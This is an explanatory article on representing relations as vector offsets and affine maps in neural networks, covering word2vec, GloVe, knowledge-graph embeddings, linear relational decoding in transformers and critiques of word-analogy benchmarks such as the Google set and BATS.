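# Relations as vector offsets and affine maps in neural networks

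## What does it mean to represent a relation as an offset or an affine map?

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a network that handles words, people, places or images has to represent each one as a vector (an ordered list of numbers), called its embedding. In a network that learns from text, training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts usually end up with similar vectors.

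A simple operation on embeddings can sometimes represent a relation between two things, such as a country and its capital. Adding a certain fixed vector to the embedding of France may give roughly the embedding of Paris, and adding the same vector to the embedding of Japan may give roughly that of Tokyo. Such a vector is called an offset. An affine map is a more general operation that multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector.

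### Vectors, facts and hidden states

Word embeddings often have a few hundred entries, too many to picture, but the geometry of arrows in a plane carries over. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) have cosine similarity 1 although they are two units apart.

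The standard notation for a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of Miles Davis (subject), plays the instrument (relation), trumpet (object). The same relation links Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Large collections of such triples are called knowledge graphs. The order of a triple matters, because finding a city's state is a different problem from finding a state's cities.

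Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts as an embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding two outputs to the vector: one from an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the output head turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

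A hidden state therefore depends on context, unlike a word's embedding in a fixed dictionary. It also accumulates information as it passes through the layers. On the account that Hernandez and colleagues adopt, the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" encodes, by the middle layers, that he played the trumpet and came from Alton, Illinois. So when researchers study relations inside a language model, the subject vector is usually a hidden state from a middle layer, and the object vector is the late hidden state that the output head decodes as "trumpet".

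### Offset, linear map, affine map

Write s for the subject's vector and o for the object's. All the maps at issue belong to one family:

o = Ws + b

W is a matrix and b is a vector, and both are the same for every subject of a given relation. If W is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged, then o = s + b and the relation is an offset. If b is zero, then o = Ws and the map is purely linear. Paccanaro and Hinton trained such relation matrices in 2001 and called the method linear relational embedding. In general, an affine map uses both W and b. Researchers use "linear" loosely, and the "linear relational embeddings" that Hernandez and colleagues look for in language models are affine.

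An affine map is much more flexible than an offset. For embeddings of 300 numbers, an offset has 300 adjustable values, while an affine map has 300 × 300 + 300 = 90,300. So a relation that fits an offset has a much more specific structure than one that fits only an affine map.

The textbook example of an offset needs only two dimensions. Let man be (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (3, 0) and queen (3, 1). Then

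woman − man = (0, 1) and queen − king = (0, 1).

The same vector, (0, 1), leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", we add this offset to king and get (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), which is queen. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so king − man and queen − woman are also equal, both being (2, 0). Psychologists proposed the same construction as a model of human analogy in 1973, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. With real embeddings, the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so researchers take the nearest one.

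Calling a vector "nearest" assumes a way of measuring closeness, which the offset itself does not need. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible affine change of coordinates keeps a constant offset constant across pairs but can change angles. Stretching the vertical axis of the example tenfold moves woman to (1, 10) and queen to (3, 10). The offset from male to female is still the same in both pairs, now (0, 10), but the cosine similarity of woman and queen rises from 0.89 to 0.98. The result of a test that uses cosine similarity therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which the network holds its vectors.

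A related difficulty arises when s and o come from different layers. Yao and colleagues argue that vectors from two places in a network need not share a coordinate system, even if they have the same number of dimensions, and that comparing their directions requires an explicit map. Setting W to the identity is straightforward within one embedding space, but between layer 10 and the last layer it also makes an assumption about how the two spaces line up.

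### What an offset cannot do

Some relations, such as marriage, cannot be exact offsets in any network, however well trained. If adding an offset b to Ann's vector gives Ben's, and adding b to Ben's gives Ann's, then adding b twice returns the original vector, so 2b = 0 and b = 0. Ann and Ben must then have the same vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, derive this for any symmetric relation, meaning one that runs both ways (they call it "reflexive"). Training only favours small errors, so the vectors need not be identical, but it still pushes the entities in a symmetric relation close together, as Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) observe in *RotatE*.

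A matrix avoids this problem. If Ann is at (2, 1), Ben is at (2, −1), and W flips the sign of the second coordinate, with b = 0, then W maps Ann to Ben and Ben to Ann while their vectors stay distinct. The same W works for another couple at (5, 3) and (5, −3). RotatE, a knowledge-graph system built by Sun and colleagues, handles symmetric relations similarly, by multiplying each coordinate by 1 or −1.

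Many-to-one relations, in which several subjects share an object, cause a more common problem. If San Diego + b = California and Fresno + b = California, subtracting b gives San Diego = Fresno. An offset moves every point by the same amount, so it can't map two different points to the same point. Suppose four cities and two states have the vectors below. Let W = diag(1, 0), the matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and let b = (3, 1).

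| City (s) | State (o) | Offset needed (o − s) | Ws | Ws + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego (1, 0) | California (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Fresno (1, 2) | California (4, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Chicago (2, 0) | Illinois (5, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Peoria (2, 2) | Illinois (5, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |

No single offset maps all four cities to their states, but the affine map does so exactly. A city's first coordinate encodes its state, and the second distinguishes it from other cities in that state. W discards the second coordinate, and b shifts the result to the state's vector. The translation b is necessary because Chicago's vector is twice San Diego's, so a purely linear map that sent San Diego to (4, 1) would send Chicago to (8, 2), which is not Illinois.

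Wang and colleagues proposed a similar fix for knowledge graphs, called TransH. It gives each relation its own hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line), projects both subject and object onto it, and then applies an offset there. Dropping the second coordinate of every city and state puts San Diego and Fresno at (1, 0) and California at (4, 0), so the single offset (3, 0) works for every pair.

An offset can score well on a relation that it cannot represent exactly if the answer is only the nearest candidate. The score can also depend on how nearness is measured, even for the same vectors. The average of the four offsets in the table is (3, 0), which sends San Diego to (4, 0) and Peoria to (5, 2). The nearer of the two states by ordinary distance is correct for all four cities, but cosine similarity puts San Diego in Illinois and Peoria in California, so only two of the four are right.

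Affine maps also have limits. The W in the table maps San Diego and Fresno to the same vector, so no map can recover the city from the state. A function gives each input only one output, so neither an offset nor an affine map can represent a one-to-many relation such as state to city, unless the task accepts any one of the correct answers or a ranked list of them.

In at least one large collection, most relations are not one-to-one. Wang and colleagues classed 1,345 relations from the knowledge graph Freebase and found that 24% were one-to-one, 23% one-to-many, 29% many-to-one and 24% many-to-many. For word embeddings, *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) derives a common offset for relations in which every pair differs by the same change in the words found nearby, as man and king differ by the words that go with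 "royal". Those relations are one-to-one, apart from synonyms. As the possible changes in context become more varied, the prediction weakens, until related words need only share their components in some subspace. The first coordinate, which Fresno and San Diego share, is a simple example of such a subspace.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a network "represents city-to-state as an affine map" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

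Representing a relation as an offset or an affine map can mean that some map of this form computes the object from the subject. This is trivially true for a single pair, since the difference between any two vectors of the same dimension is an offset from one to the other. It is nearly as trivial when the map comes from the network's own computation, because any smooth function is approximately affine near a given point. The slope there is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in output for a small change in input. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that such an approximation assumes only that the function from subject to object is differentiable.

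A stronger claim is that the same W and b work for every pair in the relation. This is a real constraint, while the claim that each pair has some W and b of its own is weak. Even so, a good fit to known pairs may show very little. In d dimensions, an affine map can fit d + 1 pairs exactly, whatever the objects are, as long as the subjects are in general position. In the plane, the three pairs for San Diego, Fresno and Chicago fix W and b completely, so Peoria is the only city in the table that tests them. In 300 dimensions, the map can fit 301 pairs exactly, which is more than many relations have in a test set. Evidence for a shared map therefore has to come from subjects that were not used to fit it.

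A map's accuracy on new subjects still has to be compared with a baseline. If nine out of ten cities in a test were Californian, the map with W = 0 and b = California would be right 90% of the time while ignoring the city. Results also depend on the setting. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that a claim of this type is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The survey cites a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which looks linear or not depending on the feature tested. Linear classifiers that read its hidden states distinguished black discs from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

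The strongest claim is that the network itself uses the map, or something equivalent to it, to produce its answer. Accurate prediction cannot establish this. Suppose each city's vector had a third coordinate that also encoded the state, and the later layers used only that one. The map in the table, which relies on the first coordinate, would still give the correct state for every city, but changing the first coordinate would not change the network's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation, which concerns whether a linear or affine readout can recover the information, from use, which concerns whether the later computation depends on it.

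Testing whether a model uses such a map requires intervening on its hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues invert their fitted map to calculate how the hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar". They then make that change while the model runs and check whether "guitar" becomes its top prediction.

Researchers can examine the mechanism in more detail in small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts and found that each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, one per relation. The MLP selected the queried attribute. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitably rebuilt embeddings that encoded an entirely new set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, which it should not have been able to do if it had stored the original facts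 as a lookup table.

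## How were word analogies first solved by adding and subtracting vectors?

Offsets between word embeddings became famous in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig published *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They studied embeddings from a recurrent neural network language model, which reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word. They hadn't trained the network on analogies, but the offset from "apple" to "apples" was close to the offset from "car" to "cars", and king − man + woman was close to queen.

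To measure how often this worked, the three researchers wrote a set of 8,000 grammar questions, known as the MSR set, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" Mikolov, Chen and colleagues later reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that embeddings of this kind, with 640 numbers per word, answered 35% of the questions correctly. That is far above chance, because the answer could be any word in the vocabulary.

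### The offset method

For a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the offset method completes the parallelogram and returns the nearest word by cosine similarity:

answer = the word x, other than a, a* and b, with the highest cos(x, a* − a + b)

Take "big is to biggest as small is to what?" and suppose the embeddings are big (1, 4), biggest (1, 4.5), small (4, 1) and smallest (4.5, 2.5). The offset from big to biggest is (0, 0.5), and adding it to small gives (4, 1.5). The cosine similarities to that point are:

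| Word | Cosine similarity to (4, 1.5) |
|---|---|
| small | 0.994 |
| smallest | 0.989 |
| big | 0.568 |
| biggest | 0.546 |

The nearest word is "small", which is part of the question. Input exclusion removes the three given words from the candidates, so the method returns "smallest", which is correct even though the offsets, (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), differ a good deal. Exclusion matters just as much with real embeddings. Linzen (2016) found in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that without it, the method nearly always returns one of the question's own words.

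### How skip-gram learns from neighbouring words

Recurrent networks were slow to train. One that Mikolov, Chen and colleagues used for comparison had taken about eight weeks on a single processor. They proposed two much simpler models and released them as the software word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

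Skip-gram moves through the text one word at a time. At each word w it picks a random number R between 1 and a maximum such as 10, then takes the R words on either side as neighbours. Close neighbours therefore enter the training data more often than distant ones. Every word has two vectors: v, for when it is the word in the middle, and u, for when it is a neighbour. The model gives the probability of finding neighbour c near w as

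p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v_w)

and training adjusts all the vectors to raise the average of log p(c | w) over the text. After training, the v vectors serve as the embeddings.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can hold millions of words, so computing it at every step costs too much. The first version of skip-gram approximated it with a tree of binary choices (hierarchical softmax). Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced negative sampling, which replaces the prediction with an easier task: telling real neighbours from random words. For each real pair (w, c), the program draws k random words n₁, …, n_k and adjusts the vectors to increase

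log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σ_i log σ(−u_{n_i} · v_w), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that a pair is real. The first term rewards a large dot product for the real pair, and the other terms reward small or negative ones for the random pairs. Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that without random pairs, the program could reach an almost perfect score by giving every word the same long vector.

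To increase the objective, each training step moves v_w towards u_c, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(u_c · v_w), and away from each random word's vector u_n, by an amount proportional to σ(u_n · v_w). This gives similar words similar embeddings. For example, if "France" and "Italy" both often occur near "border" and "minister", training pulls their embeddings towards the same vectors. Later work showed that this training amounts to approximately factorising a table of pointwise mutual information, or PMI (the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance).

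Two adjustments make the program use very common words less often. It draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of common words in the text, keeping each one with probability √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues reason that seeing "France" near "Paris" is informative, unlike seeing it near "the".

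### How GloVe learns from co-occurrence counts

Skip-gram never counts how often two words occur together in the whole text. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built a model that starts from those counts. Let X_ij be the number of times word j occurs near word i, with a neighbour d words away adding 1/d to the count, and let P(j | i) be X_ij divided by the total for word i. Their example compares "ice" with "steam" in a text of 6 billion words:

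| Neighbour k | P(k given ice) | P(k given steam) | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 | −2.5 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 | 0.3 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The probability of finding a word near "ice" or "steam" mostly reflects how common that word is. "Water" is frequent near both and "fashion" is rare near both, so neither separates ice from steam. The probability near "ice" divided by the probability near "steam" is close to 1 for "water" and "fashion", large for "solid" and small for "gas".

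GloVe's design ties these ratios to offsets. Pennington and colleagues required the difference between two word vectors to determine the ratio, through a dot product with the neighbour's vector:

(w_ice − w_steam) · u_k = log [P(k | ice) / P(k | steam)]

This holds if w_i · u_k = log P(k | i) for every word i. Since P(k | i) is a count divided by a total that depends only on i, a constant b_i can absorb the total. A matching constant c_k for the neighbour makes the roles of the two words interchangeable, and the condition becomes w_i · u_k + b_i + c_k = log X_ik. Real counts cannot satisfy it exactly with a few hundred numbers per word, so training minimises the weighted squared error

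J = Σ_ij f(X_ij) (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

The weight f(x) is (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise. A pair with a count of 10 gets a weight of about 0.18, and pairs that never occur together are left out. Pennington and colleagues add a word's two vectors, w and u, to get its final embedding.

### The Google test set and the first scores

The MSR questions covered only grammar. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a larger set, usually called the Google analogy test set, with five semantic and nine syntactic categories. They listed word pairs by hand for each category and combined them into questions. Linzen gives the number in each category:

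| Category | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | **8,869** |
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 506 |
| All capitals | Harare, Zimbabwe | 4,524 |
| City and state | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currency | Iran, rial | 866 |
| Male and female | brother, sister | 506 |
| **Syntactic** | | **10,675** |
| Nationality | Switzerland, Swiss | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 1,560 |
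| Plural nouns | mouse, mice | 1,332 |
| Comparative | tough, tougher | 1,332 |
| Superlative | easy, easiest | 1,122 |
| Present participle | read, reading | 1,056 |
| Adjective to adverb | rapid, rapidly | 992 |
| Third-person verbs | work, works | 870 |
| Opposites | ethical, unethical | 812 |

Questions about capitals and American cities make up 85% of the semantic set, so the semantic score mostly measures knowledge of geography. Every answer is a single word, and only an exact match counts. Because synonyms count as mistakes, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues expected that no model would reach 100%.

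These were the main early results, in percent correct with the offset method and input exclusion:

| Model | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 | Mikolov, Chen and colleagues |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 15.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 | Mikolov, Chen and colleagues |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 | Mikolov, Chen and colleagues |
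| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | Mikolov, Chen and colleagues |
| Skip-gram, negative sampling | 300 | 1 billion | 61 | 61 | 61 | Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues |
| Skip-gram, negative sampling | 300 | 6 billion | 73.0 | 66.0 | 69.1 | Pennington and colleagues |
| GloVe | 300 | 6 billion | 77.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 | Pennington and colleagues |
| GloVe | 300 | 42 billion | 81.9 | 69.3 | 75.0 | Pennington and colleagues |

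Most rows differ in more than the model, so they do not compare the models fairly. When both were trained on the same 6 billion words, GloVe beat skip-gram by only 2.6 points. GloVe's best score, 75%, required training on seven times as much text.

One word pair gives a noisy estimate of a relation. When Mikolov, Chen and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. Their sample answers include some errors. The offset from copper to its symbol, Cu, correctly gave Au for gold, but it gave plutonium instead of U for uranium. The offset from Japan to sushi gave bratwurst for Germany, but it gave tapas, which are Spanish, for France.

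### Rewriting the offset as three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the offset method can be described without any offset. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity of two words is just their dot product, so

cos(x, a* − a + b) = [cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)] / ‖a* − a + b‖

The denominator is the same for every candidate x, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The method therefore picks a word that is similar to a* and b but dissimilar to a. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", this is a word similar to "woman" and "king" but dissimilar to "man". Levy and Goldberg named this sum 3CosAdd.

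Written this way, the method has a visible weakness: one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which their vectors produced these similarities:

| Candidate | To England | To London | To Baghdad | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | **0.244** | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | **0.259** |

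Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but the difference is only 0.018. Mosul's extra similarity to Baghdad is 0.038, and the sum favours the wrong answer. Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead:

cos(x, a*) · cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Because the similarities are multiplied, proportional differences between them affect the score. Iraq's similarity to England is more than 1.5 times Mosul's, so Iraq scores higher.

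Levy and Goldberg built the vectors in this example by counting words in Wikipedia, not by training a neural network. Each dimension stands for a neighbouring word in a particular position, up to two places before or after. Each entry is the PMI of the word and that neighbour in that position, with negative values set to zero. The vectors have hundreds of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. A person can interpret them; for example, the highest entries for "king" correspond to names of monarchs.

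They compared these count-based vectors with skip-gram embeddings trained on the same text. They also tried a third rule, PairDirection, which ignores where the words are and checks only whether the two offsets point the same way. It picks the x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a). The scores, in percent, were:

| Rule | Vectors | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | Skip-gram | 54.0 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
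| 3CosAdd | Count-based | 29.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| 3CosMul | Skip-gram | 59.1 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| 3CosMul | Count-based | 56.8 | 68.2 | 38.4 |
| PairDirection | Skip-gram | 9.3 | 14.5 | 44.8 |
| PairDirection | Count-based | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45.2 |

PairDirection fails on the MSR and Google questions because direction alone leaves too many candidates. With king at (3, 0) and a male-to-female offset of (0, 1), a word at (3, 50) scores as well as queen at (3, 1). Levy and Goldberg note that the rule tends to find female words unrelated to royalty. PairDirection does best on SemEval, a 2012 test of 79 semantic relations, where the task is to rank a short list of word pairs. The words in each pair are already related, so the ranking depends mainly on direction. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used PairDirection for SemEval and 3CosAdd for their grammar questions.

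3CosMul did not always have an advantage. Pennington and colleagues found that it did worse than the ordinary offset method in almost all their experiments.

### What the early authors concluded

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues described many linguistic patterns as vector offsets, or linear translations, and found this somewhat surprising. They doubted that skip-gram's simple method of comparing words by a dot product fully explained the result, because embeddings from highly non-linear recurrent networks also improved on analogies with more training text. They also explained why Russia + river lies close to Volga River. Dot products in skip-gram correspond to logarithms of probabilities, so adding two word vectors multiplies each neighbouring word's probability given one word by its probability given the other. Only neighbours that are likely for both words keep a high probability.

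Levy and Goldberg found that count-based vectors solved about as many analogies as skip-gram vectors when both were tested with 3CosMul. They argued that neural training preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts and does not discover new ones. With the offset method, however, skip-gram led by 25 points on the MSR set and 18 on the Google set, so the count-based vectors contained the information, but addition and subtraction recovered it less well. Pennington and colleagues also held that counting and predicting are not fundamentally different, because both draw on the same statistics.

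None of this explained why training produces such regular offsets, and Goldberg and Levy admitted that they did not really know why skip-gram's objective gives good word representations. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) still called the theoretical origin of the analogies unclear in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They regard the analogies as the precursor of the linear structure that researchers now find in large language models.

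## What does a high score on an analogy benchmark show?

Much of a typical score on an analogy benchmark comes from related words already being close together in the embedding. The offset method picks the word nearest to a* − a + b, and the right answer may be nearest because it is already a close neighbour of b, as "cars" is of "car". A high score therefore does not by itself show that an embedding represents relations as consistent offsets, though many researchers took it as evidence of this after 2013, when analogy questions became a standard way to judge word embeddings. Tests that examine the offsets themselves still find some regularity, mostly in grammatical inflections such as plurals and verb endings, and much less in facts such as which city is a country's capital.

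### Answering the questions without the offset

Linzen measured how much the offset contributes by solving the Google questions with parts of the method removed. The test used three sets of skip-gram embeddings, all from the same text (English Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages). They differed mainly in how many neighbours on each side of a word skip-gram learned from: two, five or ten. Besides the offset method, Linzen tried three simpler rules, all with input exclusion:

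| Rule | Returns the word nearest to |
|---|---|
| Offset method | a* − a + b |
| Ignore-a | a* + b |
| Only-b | b |
| Add-opposite | b − (a* − a) |

Only-b uses no information about the relation. Add-opposite moves away from b in the wrong direction, so it can succeed only if the answer is so close to b that the direction hardly matters. The overall accuracies, in percent, were:

| Neighbours on each side | Offset method | Ignore-a | Only-b |
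|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The offset method always beat the simpler rules, so the offset contributes something. But with five or ten neighbours, about a quarter of the questions could be answered without the analogy. The embeddings with the lowest raw accuracy, 53%, gained the most from the offset, and Linzen regards them as the best evidence of the three for consistent offsets.

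Results varied widely by category. For plurals, with five neighbours on each side, Only-b got 70% of the questions right, and even Add-opposite got 45%. Plural questions therefore mostly test whether a noun's plural is close to its singular. The simpler rules did poorly on superlatives such as "easiest", so success there is much better evidence for an offset.

Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. A test of consistent offsets should give the same accuracy in both directions, because if an offset leads from "scream" to "screaming", the negative of that offset leads back. The offset method tended to lose accuracy in the same categories as Only-b (a correlation of 0.72), which again suggests that the scores depend partly on how close the words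 are to each other.

The result for cities needs some caution. Linzen attributes it to the many-to-one relation between cities and states, which rules out a single exact offset, but that problem exists in both directions. The reversed questions also have many true answers, only one of which counts as correct, as in "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" Neither problem explains the drop for capitals, since each country in that category has one capital.

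Without input exclusion, Linzen's embeddings gave b as the answer in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so the answer was almost never correct. Accuracy falls less in some other embeddings. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) reports that allowing the input words cut the Google score of GloVe embeddings from 72% to 19% with 300 numbers per word, but only from 46% to 30% with 50 numbers.

### How closeness outweighs the offset

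Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain these results by splitting the score into three terms. Let o_a = a* − a be the offset of the given pair, and let o_b = b* − b be the offset that leads from b to the correct answer, b*. Leaving vector lengths aside, the offset method scores b* by the dot product (b + o_a) · b*. Multiplying out gives

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b*

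and since b* = b + o_b, the last term equals o_a · b + o_a · o_b. So the score is proportional to

b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term measures how similar b is to the answer. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to detect. The third does not involve b*, so it cannot affect which candidate is chosen.

A small example shows how the first term can decide the result. Take "dog is to dogs as car is to what?" and suppose the embeddings are dog (8, 4, 1), dogs (8, 1, 4), car (1, 4, 8), cars (4, 4, 7) and trucks (4, −4, 7). They all have length 9, so the dot products rank the candidates in the same order as cosine similarity. The offset from dog to dogs is (0, −3, 3). For each candidate x, the terms are:

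| Candidate x | b · x | o_a · (x − b) | o_a · b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 81 | 0 | 12 | 93 |
| cars | 76 | −3 | 12 | 85 |
| trucks | 44 | 21 | 12 | 77 |

Input exclusion removes "car", and "cars" then scores highest. This answer is correct, even though the offset from "car" to "cars" is (3, 0, −1), at slightly more than a right angle to the offset from "dog" to "dogs". "Trucks" fits the dog-to-dogs offset far better but scores lower because it is further from "car".

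Real embeddings show the same imbalance. Fournier and colleagues calculated the terms for 40 relations, using the skip-gram embeddings that Google trained on news articles. On average, the similarity between b and b* was large and positive. The agreement between offsets was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller.

The same algebra shows why b usually wins when it is allowed to. If all embeddings have length 1, then b scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, so b* beats it only if

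o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b*

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition becomes cos(o_a, o_b) > 0.5, so the angle between them must be less than 60°. In the Google News embeddings, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was about 0.3 for inflections and lower for other types of relation, so most questions fail this condition.

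A simpler explanation, suggested earlier by Schluter and by Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, is that a and a* are often so close together that adding their difference barely moves b. Fournier and colleagues reject this because the offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to reach b*, o_a should be too. They also found that the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding o_a moves b a long way, but mostly in a direction where there are no words, so b remains the nearest word.

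### Scores on a wider range of relations

The Google questions also flatter embeddings through their choice of relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set called BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types:

- **Inflections** are forms of the same word, such as student and students.
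- **Derivation** makes new words with prefixes and suffixes, such as life and lifeless.
- **Encyclopedic relations** are facts about the world, such as Greece and Athens.
- **Lexicographic relations** concern word meanings, such as the synonyms sofa and couch.

BATS accepts more than one answer where several are reasonable. For example, a dog is both a mammal and a canine. GloVe embeddings that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored only 28.5% on BATS, even though accepting several answers should make the questions easier. Count-based embeddings scored 22.1%, with a similar pattern of easy and hard relations. They scored 77% on countries and capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 16% on exact synonyms and 0% on animals and their shelters. They scored only 25% on male and female pairs, the relation in the well-known king and queen example.

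The errors often fit the closeness explanation. Gladkova and colleagues report that for "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", their embeddings typically gave "potatoes" instead of "brown". Input exclusion rules out "potato" but not "potatoes", which is one of the nearest neighbours of "potato".

Rogers and colleagues tested another set of GloVe embeddings on BATS. They compared the offset method with LRCos, which uses many known pairs at once. For male and female words, LRCos trains a classifier on known female words, then looks for a word that the classifier considers female and that is also close to "king". Their accuracies, in percent, were:

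| Type of relation | Offset method | Offset method, input words allowed | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 59.5 | 10.5 | 77.9 |
| Derivation | 8.2 | 0.3 | 29.0 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.3 | 10.8 | 45.1 |
| Lexicographic | 10.2 | 2.1 | 25.2 |
| All | 26.1 | 6.0 | 44.3 |

LRCos has an advantage over the offset method because it learns from many pairs instead of one. Still, its results show that a low score doesn't mean an embedding lacks information about a relation, since the information may be in a form that a single offset does not recover. Allowing the input words as answers made almost no difference to LRCos, which still scored 44.7% overall.

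The offset method works best on inflections, but success on them reveals little about reasoning. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call such questions trivially easy. Given "try" and "trying", anyone can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means. Skip-gram and GloVe can't use this shortcut, because they treat each word as a unit and ignore its spelling. Their success with inflections is therefore informative about their geometry, even if it isn't evidence of human-like analogy.

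### How much does the offset add to closeness?

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by the cosine similarity of b and b*. The offset method's accuracy rose steeply with it:

| Similarity of b and b* | Share of questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 |

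LRCos showed the same trend, rising from 2% to 89% over the same range. Rogers and colleagues conclude that an analogy score mostly reflects whether the relations chosen for the test happen to link words that are close together in the embedding space. No embedding could do well on every relation this way, because a word takes part in too many relations for all its partners to be close to it.

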